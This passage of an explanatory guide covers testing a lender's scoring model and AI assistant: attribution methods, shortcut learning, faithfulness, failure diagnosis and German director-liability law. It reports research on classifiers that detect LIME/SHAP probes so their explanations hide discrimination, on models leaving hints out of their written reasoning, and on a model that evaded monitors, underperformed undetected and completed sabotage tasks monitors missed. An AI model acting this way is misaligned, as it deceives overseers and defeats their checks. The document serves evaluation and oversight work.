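over all orders in which the tester could add the inputs. *S* stands for the inputs she has added before *i*, and *v* is the average score with those values in place. Five inputs can come in 120 orders, but these involve only 32 different combinations, so the lender can calculate every share exactly. With 30 inputs there would be more than a billion combinations. SHAP, a widely used method for computing Shapley values, therefore often works with a sample of them. LIME, another common method, makes many altered copies of an input and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for them.

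Shapley values always add up to the score, whether the model is good or bad, so a correct total is no evidence that the model reasons well. A model may also use a feature whose Shapley value is 0. For example, if a higher age raised the risk for people in new jobs and lowered it by the same amount for everyone else, the two effects could cancel out in the average.

### Sorting the cases

Suppose the tester goes through 200 applicants in this way and gets the following result:

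| | Plausible explanation | Implausible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible output | 165 | 12 |
| Implausible output | 15 | 8 |

Checking only the outputs would have found 23 suspicious cases and passed the 12 in the top right cell, including the 43-year-old. For each of these 12, the tester should create an applicant who has the suspicious feature but not the proper reason for a high score. The surgeon, who is new in her job but has no debts, is such an applicant, and her score of 28% confirms the shortcut.

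An implausible explanation shouldn't count as a failure without a confirming test, because the officer's expectations may be wrong. For example, he might expect having no debts to lower the risk, but the rule that more debt means more risk can fail near 0% debt.

When the output is implausible but the explanation makes sense, the input may be wrong. If a shop assistant gets a score of 1% and the attribution method attributes most of it to her income, the tester should check the income field, which may contain 380,000 euros instead of 38,000. The eight cases in which both the output and the explanation are implausible are ordinary failures, and their attributions can help locate the fault.

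### Shortcuts that explanations have exposed

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known shortcut of this kind. The researchers used heat maps to show how much each part of a picture contributed to an image classifier's result. For many horse pictures, the map highlighted the bottom edge, where a small line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had this text. When the researchers removed it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier classified the car as a horse.

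The title refers to a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to the body language of its questioners. The classifier had likewise passed its normal test, because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and many had the same text.

Nobody can look at thousands of heat maps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also had a program group similar ones. A person then needs to look at only a few examples from each group. The lender could do the same with its attributions. A group of applicants whose scores depend almost entirely on the job field would stand out, even if the tester had never examined any of them individually.

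*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) describes a more dangerous case, in models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Developers had often taken the images of infected patients from one source and those of other patients from another, so a model could do well by recognising the source. The models performed almost perfectly on new images from the same sources and much worse on images from other hospitals.

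Attributions showed that the models relied partly on the lungs but also on the edges of the images and on the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by training an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generator changed these markers as well as the lungs. The agreement between two very different methods, together with the models' poor results at other hospitals, is stronger evidence than the attributions alone.

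In both studies, a person could recognise the bad reason immediately. A doctor, for example, knows that a letter in the corner of an X-ray has nothing to do with the disease. The lender's shortcut is harder to recognise because a short time in the job does justify a higher score, but not one this high.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

These checks work only if the explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it reports what actually determined the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue against measuring faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation is good, since those people don't know how the model reached its output. They also suggest treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a simplified account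 of a complex model will always leave something out.

Fresz and colleagues make the same distinction, calling faithfulness "correctness" and agreement with prior knowledge "coherence". They point out that an explanation with no guarantee of correctness can still sound plausible and may increase *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

The worst explanation for the lender would be one that sounds sensible when the model is relying on a shortcut. If a faulty explanation program reported that debt had added 0.15 and the job 0.06, the figures would match the loan officer's expectations and the tester would pass the case. A faithful explanation that sounds wrong is far more useful to the tester.

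The tester can check whether an explanation is faithful by changing the inputs it names. The attribution for the sound model gives debt the largest share, 0.15, so replacing the 43-year-old's ratio with ratios from the reference group should lower the score considerably. On average, it would fall from 0.31 to 0.13. This drop of 0.18 is larger than debt's share because his new job is still in place, while the share also reflects combinations without it. If the score fell only to 0.29, the explanation would be wrong, however reasonable it sounded.

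### Where explanation methods fail

Some methods produce explanations that hardly depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the important parts of an image. In one test they replaced the numbers a network had learned with random ones, and in another they trained a network on shuffled labels. If a method explains the network, either change should produce a very different picture. Some methods passed, but others, including Guided Backpropagation, still highlighted much the same outlines. These pictures look convincing because people expect an explanation to highlight the outlines of the object in the image, such as a bird.

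The lender can run the second test on its own method. It shuffles the labels "repaid" and "defaulted" among its past loans, retrains the model and computes the attributions again. The new model can't have learned how debt relates to default. If debt still comes out as the main reason for most high scores, the tester shouldn't rely on the method.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) later tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that nobody is looking for, in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in the training images, such as a visible tag or a blurred background, and tried three kinds of explanation. All three were ineffective when the user did not know about the shortcut beforehand, especially if it was hard to see, like the blur. Some attributions also pointed to a shortcut that the model wasn't using.

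This means that a clean set of attributions is weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts. The discovery about the horses is consistent with this, because the text there was a separate object that a heat map could highlight. At the lender, an attribution can only divide the score among the five inputs, so it would never reveal the problem with the farmer.

A dishonest developer can also manipulate explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the way both methods send a model many artificial inputs. They built a classifier that detected whether an input was real or artificial, then applied a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless rule to everything else. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly tested the harmless rule, and their explanations often gave the protected characteristic little weight. For one of the datasets, which contained German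 credit applicants, the discriminatory rule used gender alone.

A lender that buys its scoring model from a supplier should therefore not rely only on attributions. It can also compare the scores of real applicants who are nearly alike except for one input. Because these applicants are real, the hidden rule would apply to them.

The same methods can also give misleading explanations for unusual inputs when the model was not built to deceive them. To explain the score of the 19-year-old footballer, the tester has to mix his values with those of the reference group. In eight of the 32 combinations, the age comes from him and the years in the job come from someone else. If that person has spent seven years in her job, the mixed applicant started work at 12. The training data contains no such applicant, so the model's score for this combination is close to arbitrary, but it still affects the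 footballer's attribution. Explanations are therefore least reliable for unusual applicants, whose scores the tester most wants to understand.

She can reduce the problem by taking the missing values only from people who could have them, for instance the years in the job only from other applicants under 21. This also changes the comparison. If young applicants have an average score of 0.14, the shares now account for the distance from 0.14 instead of 0.08. She should repeat the calculation with several reference groups, and treat the explanation as unusable if a different input keeps getting the largest share.

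Fresz and colleagues list two properties that can serve as further tests. *Consistency* means that identical inputs get identical explanations, which methods based on random samples do not ensure. *Continuity* means that a small change in the input or output changes the explanation only slightly. To test this, the tester could add one euro to the footballer's income and look for a jump in the shares. If the score also jumps, however, the change in the explanation may be justified.

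Since most explanation methods don't guarantee correctness, Fresz and colleagues recommend applying several to the same output. They concede that the methods can all give the same answer and still be wrong, and that there is no established way to decide between them when their answers differ. For a model with five inputs, the lender can avoid part of this difficulty by using a small decision tree or a points formula that a person can read directly.

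### Reasoning that language models write down

Many language models write intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Reasoning models often produce these steps separately from the answer, as *thinking tokens* that the user may not see. The steps read like an explanation, but the model may have reached its answer in some other way.

To test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful, researchers often add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint probably made the difference, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it.

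Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2025 with models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the models often failed to state what had driven their answers, and that for some types of hint only 25% of responses were faithful.

The 2026 paper also reports a companion study of 12 models with publicly available weights, using six types of hint. Words related to the hint appeared in 87.5% of the thinking tokens but only 28.6% of the answers, which suggests that models often leave out of the answer something that appears in their reasoning. But keyword matching is a crude measure, because a model can mention the hint without admitting that it had any influence, as in "the professor's opinion doesn't matter here". A long chain of thought is also more likely than a short answer to contain any given word.

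*Lie to Me* (2026) shows how much measured faithfulness depends on the method used to judge it. One method, which used the language model Claude Sonnet as the judge, rated 69.7% of responses as faithful. Another, which combined a search for word patterns with a second language model, rated 82.6% as faithful. For hints that invite the model to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. They can't both be right, so a single figure for how faithful a model's reasoning is deserves little trust unless people have checked a sample.

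Some findings depend less on the exact figure. *Lie to Me* reports unfaithful reasoning in every model family tested, with large differences between families. All of them disclosed hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. This matters for the lender's assistant because borrowers often say what they hope to hear.

The tester can run the same experiment with 100 questions about payments, sending each one once unchanged and once with the sentence "Your colleague told me this would be fine". Suppose the assistant changes its answer to 30 questions, and its reasoning mentions the colleague in 12 of them, or 40%. Some of those answers would have changed without the hint. If four out of 100 change when she repeats the plain questions, the hint caused only about 26 of the 30 changes, and the reasoning could mention the colleague in as many as 12 of those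 26, or 46%. The 26 changes are faults whether or not the reasoning mentions the colleague.

If the supplier shows the lender only the answers, the tester has even less evidence, but she can still change the facts and check whether the answer changes. For example, she can edit the record of the borrower who was 650 euros behind to show that the April and May payments arrived. The borrower is then only 150 euros behind, and skipping July would raise this to 400 euros, well below the lender's limit of 750. If the assistant still warns about cancellation, it wasn't relying on the overdue amount, even if it quoted the figure.

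Newer models may be harder to check by reading their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT‑6 Astra's *monitorability* was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well a monitor can spot misbehaviour from what the model writes and does. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately perform badly without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

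OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. It found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and overall the model was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The results show that a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence than it was for the older model, but not that Astra conceals its reasons when a borrower asks about July. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

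### The ISION dispute

German lawyers disagree about whether a company director can check an AI system's output for plausibility without an explanation. The dispute goes back to the Federal Supreme Court's 2011 ISION ruling. A company's board had carried out a complicated capital increase that courts later declared illegal. The board members argued that they had relied in good faith on a law firm, one of whose partners sat on the supervisory board and had suggested the plan. The court did not accept this defence.

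Under the ruling, directors who lack the necessary expertise can escape liability for following wrong advice only if they consult an independent and qualified professional, give that person all the relevant information and documents, and carefully check the advice for plausibility.

*Beratung der Geschäftsleitung durch Spezialisten als Ausweg aus der Haftung?* (Strohn, 2012) is an editorial on whether specialist advice protects directors from liability. Strohn calls the plausibility check the most problematic of the conditions for this protection. The check is meant to stop directors from hiding behind a report written to please them. A report fails if it contradicts itself, is visibly superficial, does not appear to consider the case law of the higher courts, or favours one of several competing interests without giving reasons. The director has to read the report thoroughly and ask whether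 he, as a layman, understands it and finds it convincing.

A director who relies on an expert doesn't have to repeat the expert's work. *Reliance on Experts vs Reliance on AI*, a set of slides from the Institute for Law and Finance in Frankfurt, cites a second Ision decision from 2015 and summarises the German position as a plausibility check without an independent assessment. It lists Australia as a country that does expect an independent assessment.

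These rules assume that the expert has written a report. A scoring model returns only a number, and legal writers differ widely on what a director should do with it. Langenbucher (2023) notes that some consider it impermissible for a board to use AI whose results nobody can explain, even if it is highly accurate.

Langenbucher rejects that view. As Fresz and colleagues summarise her argument, a plausibility check has never required directors to understand what goes on in an expert's mind. They compare the expert's opinion with their market knowledge, experience and intuition, and can do the same with an AI system's output. Langenbucher (2025), in *Ownership and Trust*, adds that boards constantly make decisions based on uncertain predictions. If a drug company's board considers investing in protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold, it wants to know how reliable the results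 are and what it would cost to verify them, but it doesn't need to know how the system found them.

Fresz and colleagues reply that this misdescribes the check. Directors must examine the report itself for wrong assumptions, missing information, contradictions and errors that a layperson can recognise. An output alone gives them no report to examine, so the system has to supply an explanation. Fresz and colleagues also reject the objection that this demands more of machines than of people. The law doesn't require equal treatment, and they see no reason not to insist on better explanations than human experts give if machines can provide them.

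Strohn's account supports Fresz and colleagues on what the check involves. Someone who only compares a report's conclusion with his experience won't notice that the report contradicts itself. The same comparison would miss the problem with the 43-year-old's score, because 31% fits any loan officer's experience and only the explanation reveals the shortcut.

They are less convincing when they claim a consensus that the ISION conditions apply to AI. Dubovitskaya co-wrote both their paper and the article they cite for this consensus. In Langenbucher's view, what matters is how much of the decision the board leaves to the system and how much discretion the law allows on that subject. She sees no need to treat every AI system as an expert, or every one as a mere tool like a pocket calculator.

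The limits of explanation methods also weaken the case for requiring them. Fresz and colleagues therefore ask for an estimate of each explanation's reliability as well. An unfaithful explanation reassures a director without giving them any more control. Human experts don't always give their real reasons either, as Fresz and colleagues note, but a director can at least question them.

The two sides nearly agree about the lender. Langenbucher treats credit scoring as the counterexample to AlphaFold because discrimination law limits the board's discretion. A board may take a chance on a scientific prediction, but it may not weigh the risk that its model breaks the law against the expected profit. A model that receives no protected characteristics can still use proxies for them, such as first names for gender or Saturday activities for religion. She therefore expects courts to look very closely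 at black-box models that decide on loans automatically, and less closely at explainable models that use a short list of known data.

The lender's model has such a short list, but other inputs can still stand in for age. An attribution of 0 for age doesn't prove that the model treats age groups alike, because years in a job also indicate age, and someone with 30 of them isn't young. The tester would also have to compare scores across age groups.

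ISION concerns the directors' own decisions, such as introducing the scoring model, not an employee's handling of a single application. Fresz and colleagues argue that EU data protection law entitles the rejected applicant to an explanation of an automated decision. One option is a *counterfactual*, which states what would have led to a different result, for example "With five years in your job, you would have received the loan". They consider this insufficient on its own, because it reveals little about how the model reached its decision, and recommend giving him an attribution too. Both would have to be faithful. If the lender wrongly tells the 43-year-old that his debts were the main problem, the shortcut model will still reject him after he pays them off.

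Strohn advises directors to record how they checked a report and why they found it plausible, because directors bear the burden of proof in court. The lender can keep the officer's expectations, the attribution and the tester's verdict for the same purpose, dated to show which came first. Strohn also argues that whoever drafted a proposal isn't independent enough to review it. By the same reasoning, the lender shouldn't rely only on an explanation tool from the model's vendor.

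## Finding out why a test failed

Suppose the lender runs 1,000 targeted tests on its scoring model and 40 of them fail. Some of the failures may come from errors in the tests. If a rule is wrong, retraining the model to follow it will make the scores worse. The tester therefore checks for every other cause before she attributes a failure to the model.

### Six checks, in order

| Check | Evidence that settles it |
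|---|---|
| 1. Does the failure happen again? | The same input, model version and settings produce it in repeated runs |
| 2. Is the input possible? | A written rule about valid combinations, or a loan officer who hasn't seen the score |
| 3. Is the rule or rubric right? | Outputs known to be good that break it, or an expert's reason for an exception |
| 4. Is the verdict right? | Two officers who grade the answer without knowing the judge's verdict |
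| 5. Did the software around the model alter the data? | A log of what the model received and returned, compared with the form and the stored result |
| 6. Is the model at fault? | The failure persists when the tester calls the model directly, with a possible input and a sound rule |

The early checks come first because they take minutes, while retraining can take days. The later checks also depend on their results. For example, nobody can judge whether a rule is too strict for an applicant without first checking that such an applicant could exist.

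The scoring model should return the same score for the same five inputs every time. If it doesn't, someone has probably changed the model or the software since the test. The assistant's answers vary between runs, so a failure that doesn't recur may still be real. If the assistant once allowed a borrower to skip July and then answers correctly 20 times in a row, the zero-failure bound on its failure rate is still about 14%. The tester should keep the case open and note that she couldn't reproduce it.

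The fourth check mainly concerns the assistant. If an AI judge failed an answer but both officers pass it, the judge's verdict was a false alarm. If the officers disagree, the rubric is probably unclear, and the tester goes back to the third check.

For the fifth check, she needs the exact data that went into the model. The form may show an income of 38,000 euros while the log shows 3,800, or the software may have cut off the end of a borrower's message. In either case, the model's output may have been reasonable for the input it received.

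### Faulty tests in a well-known benchmark

Faulty tests are common even where experts have checked them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model receives the project's code and a description of a problem, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. OpenAI compiled the set in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three engineers per task, and removing the flawed ones.

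OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, because they required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests used a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned. Many valid repairs failed because they had no function of that name.
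- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide, because they covered things the description had left out. One task described a single problem with a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

OpenAI picked these 138 tasks because its model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which is 16% of the 500, and the true share is higher if any of the 362 unaudited tasks are faulty. For diagnosis, however, the share among difficult tasks is more useful, because a tester also starts with failures. That share is likely to rise as models improve, because they will solve more of the sound tasks while the faulty ones remain unsolved.

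An unexpected pass can also be worth investigating. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that its knowledge of the parameter came from the project's release notes, which gave it an advantage unrelated to programming skill.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4%), while engineers in a separate review judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). The engineers formed their own view of each task before they saw the filter's analysis.

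OpenAI has an interest in blaming its models' failures on the tests. But the second audit also found tests that let incomplete repairs pass, which makes models look better than they are. The engineers named this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

### The lender's 40 failures

The tester applies the six checks to her 40 failures and gets this result:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
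| Impossible input | 9 | A 30-year-old with 20 years in the job |
| Rule too strict | 6 | The score falls from 4.9% to 4.2% when the debt-to-income ratio rises from 0% to 5% |
| Rounding | 3 | The software stores scores of 11.6% and 11.4% as 12% and 11% |
| Model | 22 | A 68-year-old with 36 years in the job gets a score of 34% |

The nine impossible applicants came from tests that changed a person's age. A program had changed 45-year-olds' ages to 30 but kept their 20 years in the job, so they would have started work at 10. It had checked only the original applicants against the rule that nobody starts work before 15. It probably also created impossible applicants in tests that passed, and the tester should remove those too.

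For the six strict rules, the tester showed a loan officer each pair of applicants without their scores. He couldn't say which was the safer borrower, so the rule that more debt must not lower the risk score shouldn't have covered debt ratios this low.

The three rounding failures broke the same rule at higher ratios. The model's score fell by 0.2 percentage points, within the permitted half a point, but the rounded score fell by a full point. When the tester called the model directly, all three cases passed.

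That leaves 22 failures of the model. If she had reported all 40, she would have overstated its faults by more than 80%.

### Reducing a failing input

A failing input usually contains details that have nothing to do with the failure. The 68-year-old earns 52,000 euros, wants to borrow 15,000 and has a debt-to-income ratio of 30%. The model gives him 34%, while the lender's simple points formula gives him 4%. Two loan officers who hadn't seen either figure expected less than 10%. The model's odds are about 12 times the formula's, and the lender's limit is a factor of 3.

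The tester looks for the smallest version of this input that still fails. She can't delete any of the five values, so she replaces them with the ordinary applicant's. With an income of 38,000 euros, a loan of 12,000 and a ratio of 25%, the model returns 33% and the formula 5%, so the test still fails. When she also replaces his 36 years in the job with 7, the model's score drops to 6% and the test passes.

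She now knows that the model fails at 36 years and passes at 7. She finds the limit in five more tests by trying a value near the middle of the remaining gap each time. The model passes at 21, 28 and 30 years and fails at 31 and 32. An age of 44 isn't possible with such a long career, so she lowers the age one year at a time and finds that 66 fails and 65 passes.

The reduced input is an otherwise ordinary applicant aged 66 with 31 years in the job. The smallest change that removes the failure is to lower either the age or the years in the job by one, so neither causes the high score on its own.

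The tester can shorten a message to the assistant in a similar way. Suppose a borrower writes 140 words about her finances and the assistant wrongly lets her skip the July payment. The tester deletes half of the sentences. If the answer is still wrong, she continues with the shorter message; otherwise, she restores the deleted sentences and deletes fewer. She sends each version ten times. She ends up with "I paid 750 euros extra in January. Can I skip July?", which gets a wrong answer in eight of ten runs, but in none when she removes the first sentence.

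Each shortened version must still require the same answer. If the tester also removed the contract clause about extra payments from the assistant's material, the assistant could not know the rule, and her original criteria would no longer apply.

*ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for diagnosing language models, looks for such limits in whole groups of failures. It pairs failures at the edge of a group with the most similar cases that passed, which helps show where the weakness ends.

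### Looking for a pattern

Of the 22 failures, 17 involve applicants over 65 with more than 30 years in one job. To judge whether failures are more common for such applicants, the tester also has to count the tests that passed. Of her 1,000 tests, 20 involved such applicants, and 17 of those (85%) failed, compared with 5 of the other 980 (0.5%). If 770 of the 1,000 tests had involved them, she would expect about 17 of the 22 failures to involve them by chance.

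Because there are only five inputs, she can find this group by listing the failure rate for every pair of bands from the coverage table. Some of the 247 possible pairs will have a high failure rate by chance, so she creates 30 new test applicants who are over 65 and have more than 30 years in the job. The model fails on 26 of them, which confirms the pattern.

Photographs and free text have no ready-made columns to sort by, so researchers have developed programs that group failures automatically. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) presented one called HUDD in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. It calculates how much each neuron contributed to each wrong result, then groups the images with similar contributions. They tried it on six networks, four of them for systems that monitor a driver's face or eyes. An engineer who looks at five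 images per group would inspect between 1.5% and 23% of the failing images, depending on the network.

To find out whether the groups made sense, Fahmy and colleagues used images from simulators, which record settings such as the angle of the head. In 57% to 88% of the groups, the images shared a setting close to a value the researchers had listed beforehand as likely to cause errors. This test covered only three networks. Some of the remaining groups also had a recognisable cause, such as two groups of faces with visible white teeth, which the training images didn't contain.

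Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested their method, Domino, on a larger scale, creating 1,235 test settings with known groups of failures in photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity. Domino found only 36% of the groups, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It also describes each group in words, and it produced the exact name in 35% of the settings.

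People can also misread a group. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 40 groups of images to 15 participants and asked them to describe where the model did badly. To check each description, they measured the model's accuracy on new images that matched it. Participants wrote more correct descriptions for groups from Domino and a similar program than for random collections of failures. But the number of images in a group that matched a description didn't predict whether the description was correct. Participants also often described the same group differently.

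A program might group ten failed photographs that all show snow, although the model handles most snowy scenes well. The tester should therefore treat the description of a group as a guess and check it with new cases, as she did with the 30 applicants.

Some newer methods build in a check of this kind. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model suggests descriptions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model rates how well each object fits the description, and the method keeps it only if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. The method confirmed that detectors have trouble with dumpsters that look like trucks, but rejected "very distant cars" because the trend was inconsistent. On the researchers' own benchmark, 73% of the ten best-fitting examples belonged to the right group, compared with 63% for the best older method.

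*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a type of network that first recognises named features and then bases its answer on them. This makes it possible to tell whether a test failed because the network misread a feature or because it read the features correctly but their combination was rare in the training data. In one experiment, a network had to add two handwritten digits, and most training pictures of two 1s were red. When two 1s were not red, the network recognised the digits but gave the wrong sum, because it had been trained on few such pictures. In another group of failures, it misread a 3 as a 2.

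Across four datasets, 78% to 100% of the ten most typical examples in CB-SLICE's groups were correctly grouped, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same kind of network. CB-SLICE needs a complete list of labelled features, which is expensive to produce for photographs. The lender's five inputs already form such a list. Its 66-year-old resembles the two 1s because each value is familiar and only the combination is rare.

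For language models, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used an AI model to identify the first major error in each wrong answer and then sort the errors into categories. They sampled about 7,000 failures from 83 models and 35 datasets and arrived at 17 categories. The second most common was leaving out something the task required. If the lender's assistant often fails to warn borrowers about cancellation, those failures would probably fall into this category. A category describes what is wrong with an answer but not why the model made the mistake, and the AI model that sorts the errors can choose the wrong category.

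Grouping methods can only sort the failures they receive. *FailureAtlas* (2025) therefore creates new inputs for image generators and searches for the smallest set of attributes that causes a failure. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes asking a person whether selected examples belong to a group and using the answers to find more members of that group.

### Four causes of a model's failure

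Once the tester knows which applicants the model fails on, she looks up similar cases in the training data. For the scoring model, she can use the distance from the section on unfamiliar inputs and list the nearest past loans. What she finds points to one of four causes:

| Cause | Similar training cases | Experiment that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Few or none | Adding suitable cases and retraining removes the failure |
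| Learned shortcut | Many, in which an irrelevant feature goes with the result | Changing only that feature changes the output |
| Conflicting labels | Several, labelled by different standards | Relabelling them by one standard and retraining removes the failure |
| Chance difference | Nothing unusual | Retraining with different random choices removes the failure and leaves overall accuracy the same |

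Eyuboglu and colleagues identified the first three of these causes in a survey of known failures, and call them rare, correlation and noisy-label groups. In their example of a shortcut, a model detects collapsed lungs by the drain that doctors insert to treat them, so it often makes mistakes on patients who haven't yet received a drain.

Conflicting labels are easy to confuse with the effects of bad luck. Two borrowers with the same five values can have different outcomes because one fell ill, and then both labels are correct. The labels conflict if one branch records loans paid off by a relative as "repaid" and another records them as "defaulted". The tester has to read the files to find out which of these explains the difference.

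Chance differences arise because training involves random choices, such as which loans each decision tree learns from. Two versions of a model can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about unusual applicants, who are too few to affect the accuracy.

For the 66-year-old, the tester finds only 12 training loans to people over 65 with more than 30 years in one job. Four of these borrowers defaulted, or 33%, which is the score the model returns. All four had worked at the same factory, which closed a few months after they borrowed. With so few loans, the closure determined the score for the whole group.

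She tests this explanation by retraining the model without the four loans, and the score for the 66-year-old falls to 7%. She removes the loans only as an experiment, because a factory closure is a real risk and the lender may have good reason to keep them in the training data. She also retrains the model ten times on the full data with different random choices. The failure occurs every time, so chance is an unlikely cause.

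*TRUE* (2026), a framework for explaining how language models reason, adds a suspected cause of failure to problems that the model solved and removes it from problems that the model failed. If the change alters the problem, *TRUE* recalculates the correct answer. The tester did much the same when she moved the applicant's age and years in the job back and forth across the limit.

The shortcut that the telephone campaign created caused two of the five failures outside the group, both involving people who have just started a job. Another two occur in only three of the ten retrained models, so they are chance differences. The tester can't explain the fifth.

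A tester can't investigate an AI assistant as thoroughly if its supplier doesn't disclose the training data. She may be able to identify which sentence triggers a wrong answer, but not which training data the model learned that answer from.

### Writing the failure down

The tester should write up each group of failures so that a colleague can repeat her work. For the 17 older applicants, the record could look like this:

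| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What failed | Scores around 33%; the formula gives about 5%, and two officers expected less than 10% |
| Versions and date | Model, rules and surrounding software used in the test |
| Smallest failing input | Age 66, 31 years in the job, otherwise ordinary |
| Smallest change that removes it | Age 65, or 30 years in the job |
| Extent | 17 of 20 original tests and 26 of 30 new ones; 5 of 980 other tests failed |
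| Other explanations checked | Repeated runs, valid input, rule, verdict, data handling, random choices in training |
| Probable cause | Missing data: 12 similar training loans, with four defaults after one factory closed |
| Evidence for the cause | Without the four loans, the score falls from 33% to 7% |
| Confidence in the cause | High for the effect of the four loans; moderate that more loans of this kind would correct the scores |
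| Still unexplained | Why some applicants in the group pass; how often such people really default |

The confidence entry has two parts because the tester has checked only one of the claims. She removed loans and saw the score fall, but she has no more loans to add. A colleague who read only "missing data, high confidence" might expect more from new data than the evidence supports.

The last field keeps the lender from treating the formula's 5% as the right answer. All eight other borrowers in the training data repaid, but the zero-failure bound for eight loans is 31%. The lender's records therefore can't show whether the true risk for a 66-year-old with 31 years in the job is 5%, 15% or 25%.

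## Deciding what to do after a failure

Of the lender's 40 failed tests, 18 failed because of errors in the tests or in the software that stores the model's scores. The tester removes the nine impossible applicants and stops applying the debt rule at very low ratios, and a programmer changes the software to store scores without rounding. A colleague should approve each correction, because deleting failed tests is also an easy way to make a bad model look good. The other 22 failures require a decision about how the lender scores applicants.

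### Seven possible responses

| Response | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the test | The input is impossible or the rule is wrong | It can hide a real failure |
| Add or correct data and retrain | The cause lies in the training data, and better data exist | It can change everyone's score |
| Add a rule around the model | The right output follows from a law, a contract or arithmetic | It covers only the cases its writer thought of |
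| Narrow the permitted inputs | The failures affect a group that the lender can describe and need not serve | It turns away legitimate applicants |
| Add a fallback | The lender can describe the group and still wants to serve it | It takes staff time, and the fallback can also be wrong |
| Accept and document the risk | The failure is rare and does little harm | The harm may fall on people who had no say |
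| Withhold release | Serious failures follow no pattern | The version in use may be no better |

A rule outside the model works well if the lender knows the right output. For example, when the law caps a fee at 1%, software can block any answer that quotes 3%. But for the 68-year-old with a score of 34%, the lender knows only that the score has little support. Capping it at 10% would not solve the problem, because the lender has little basis for that number either.

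Retraining can take days or weeks, while a restriction or a fallback can start within hours. The lender can therefore begin with a fallback and remove it once a better model has passed its tests.

### The lender's 22 failures

Seventeen failures involve applicants over 65 with more than 30 years in one job. Retraining won't help yet, because the lender has only 12 similar loans and no others to add. Removing the four borrowers from the closed factory wouldn't help either, since that would leave only eight loans.

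As a fallback, the lender chooses to have a loan officer decide these applications without seeing the model's score. If one in 1,000 applicants belongs to the group and 10,000 people apply each year, this adds ten cases a year. Excluding the group would be even less work, but it would refuse people partly because of their age. The lender's lawyers should also check the fallback, since it could make older applicants wait longer.

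Two failures come from the telephone campaign, when the software stored blank job fields as 0. Staff look up the payslips from those loans and enter the real number of years, or mark the field as missing if they can't find the number. The lender then retrains the model. Until it does, officers review anyone with 0 years in the job whose odds of default differ from the simple formula's by more than a factor of 3. That would include the surgeon with a score of 28%.

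Two other failures occur in only three of ten retrained versions of the model. The lender can run all ten versions and use the median score. If seven return 6% for an applicant and three return 25%, the median is 6%, while the average would be 11.7%.

The tester can't explain the last failure, so she creates 200 similar applicants. The model scores all of them reasonably, which puts the zero-failure bound for applicants of this kind at 1.5%. The lender accepts the risk, names an employee responsible for it, sets a date to review it and keeps the failed test in the suite.

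The lender does not have to stop using the model, because nearly all the affected applicants belong to a group it can describe and send to an officer. If the 22 failures had been scattered among ordinary applicants, the lender would have had no group to refer, and withholding the model would have been safer.

### Testing the repair

Retraining the model to correct one score can also change the scores of applicants who have nothing to do with the repair, because retraining refits all the model's splits.

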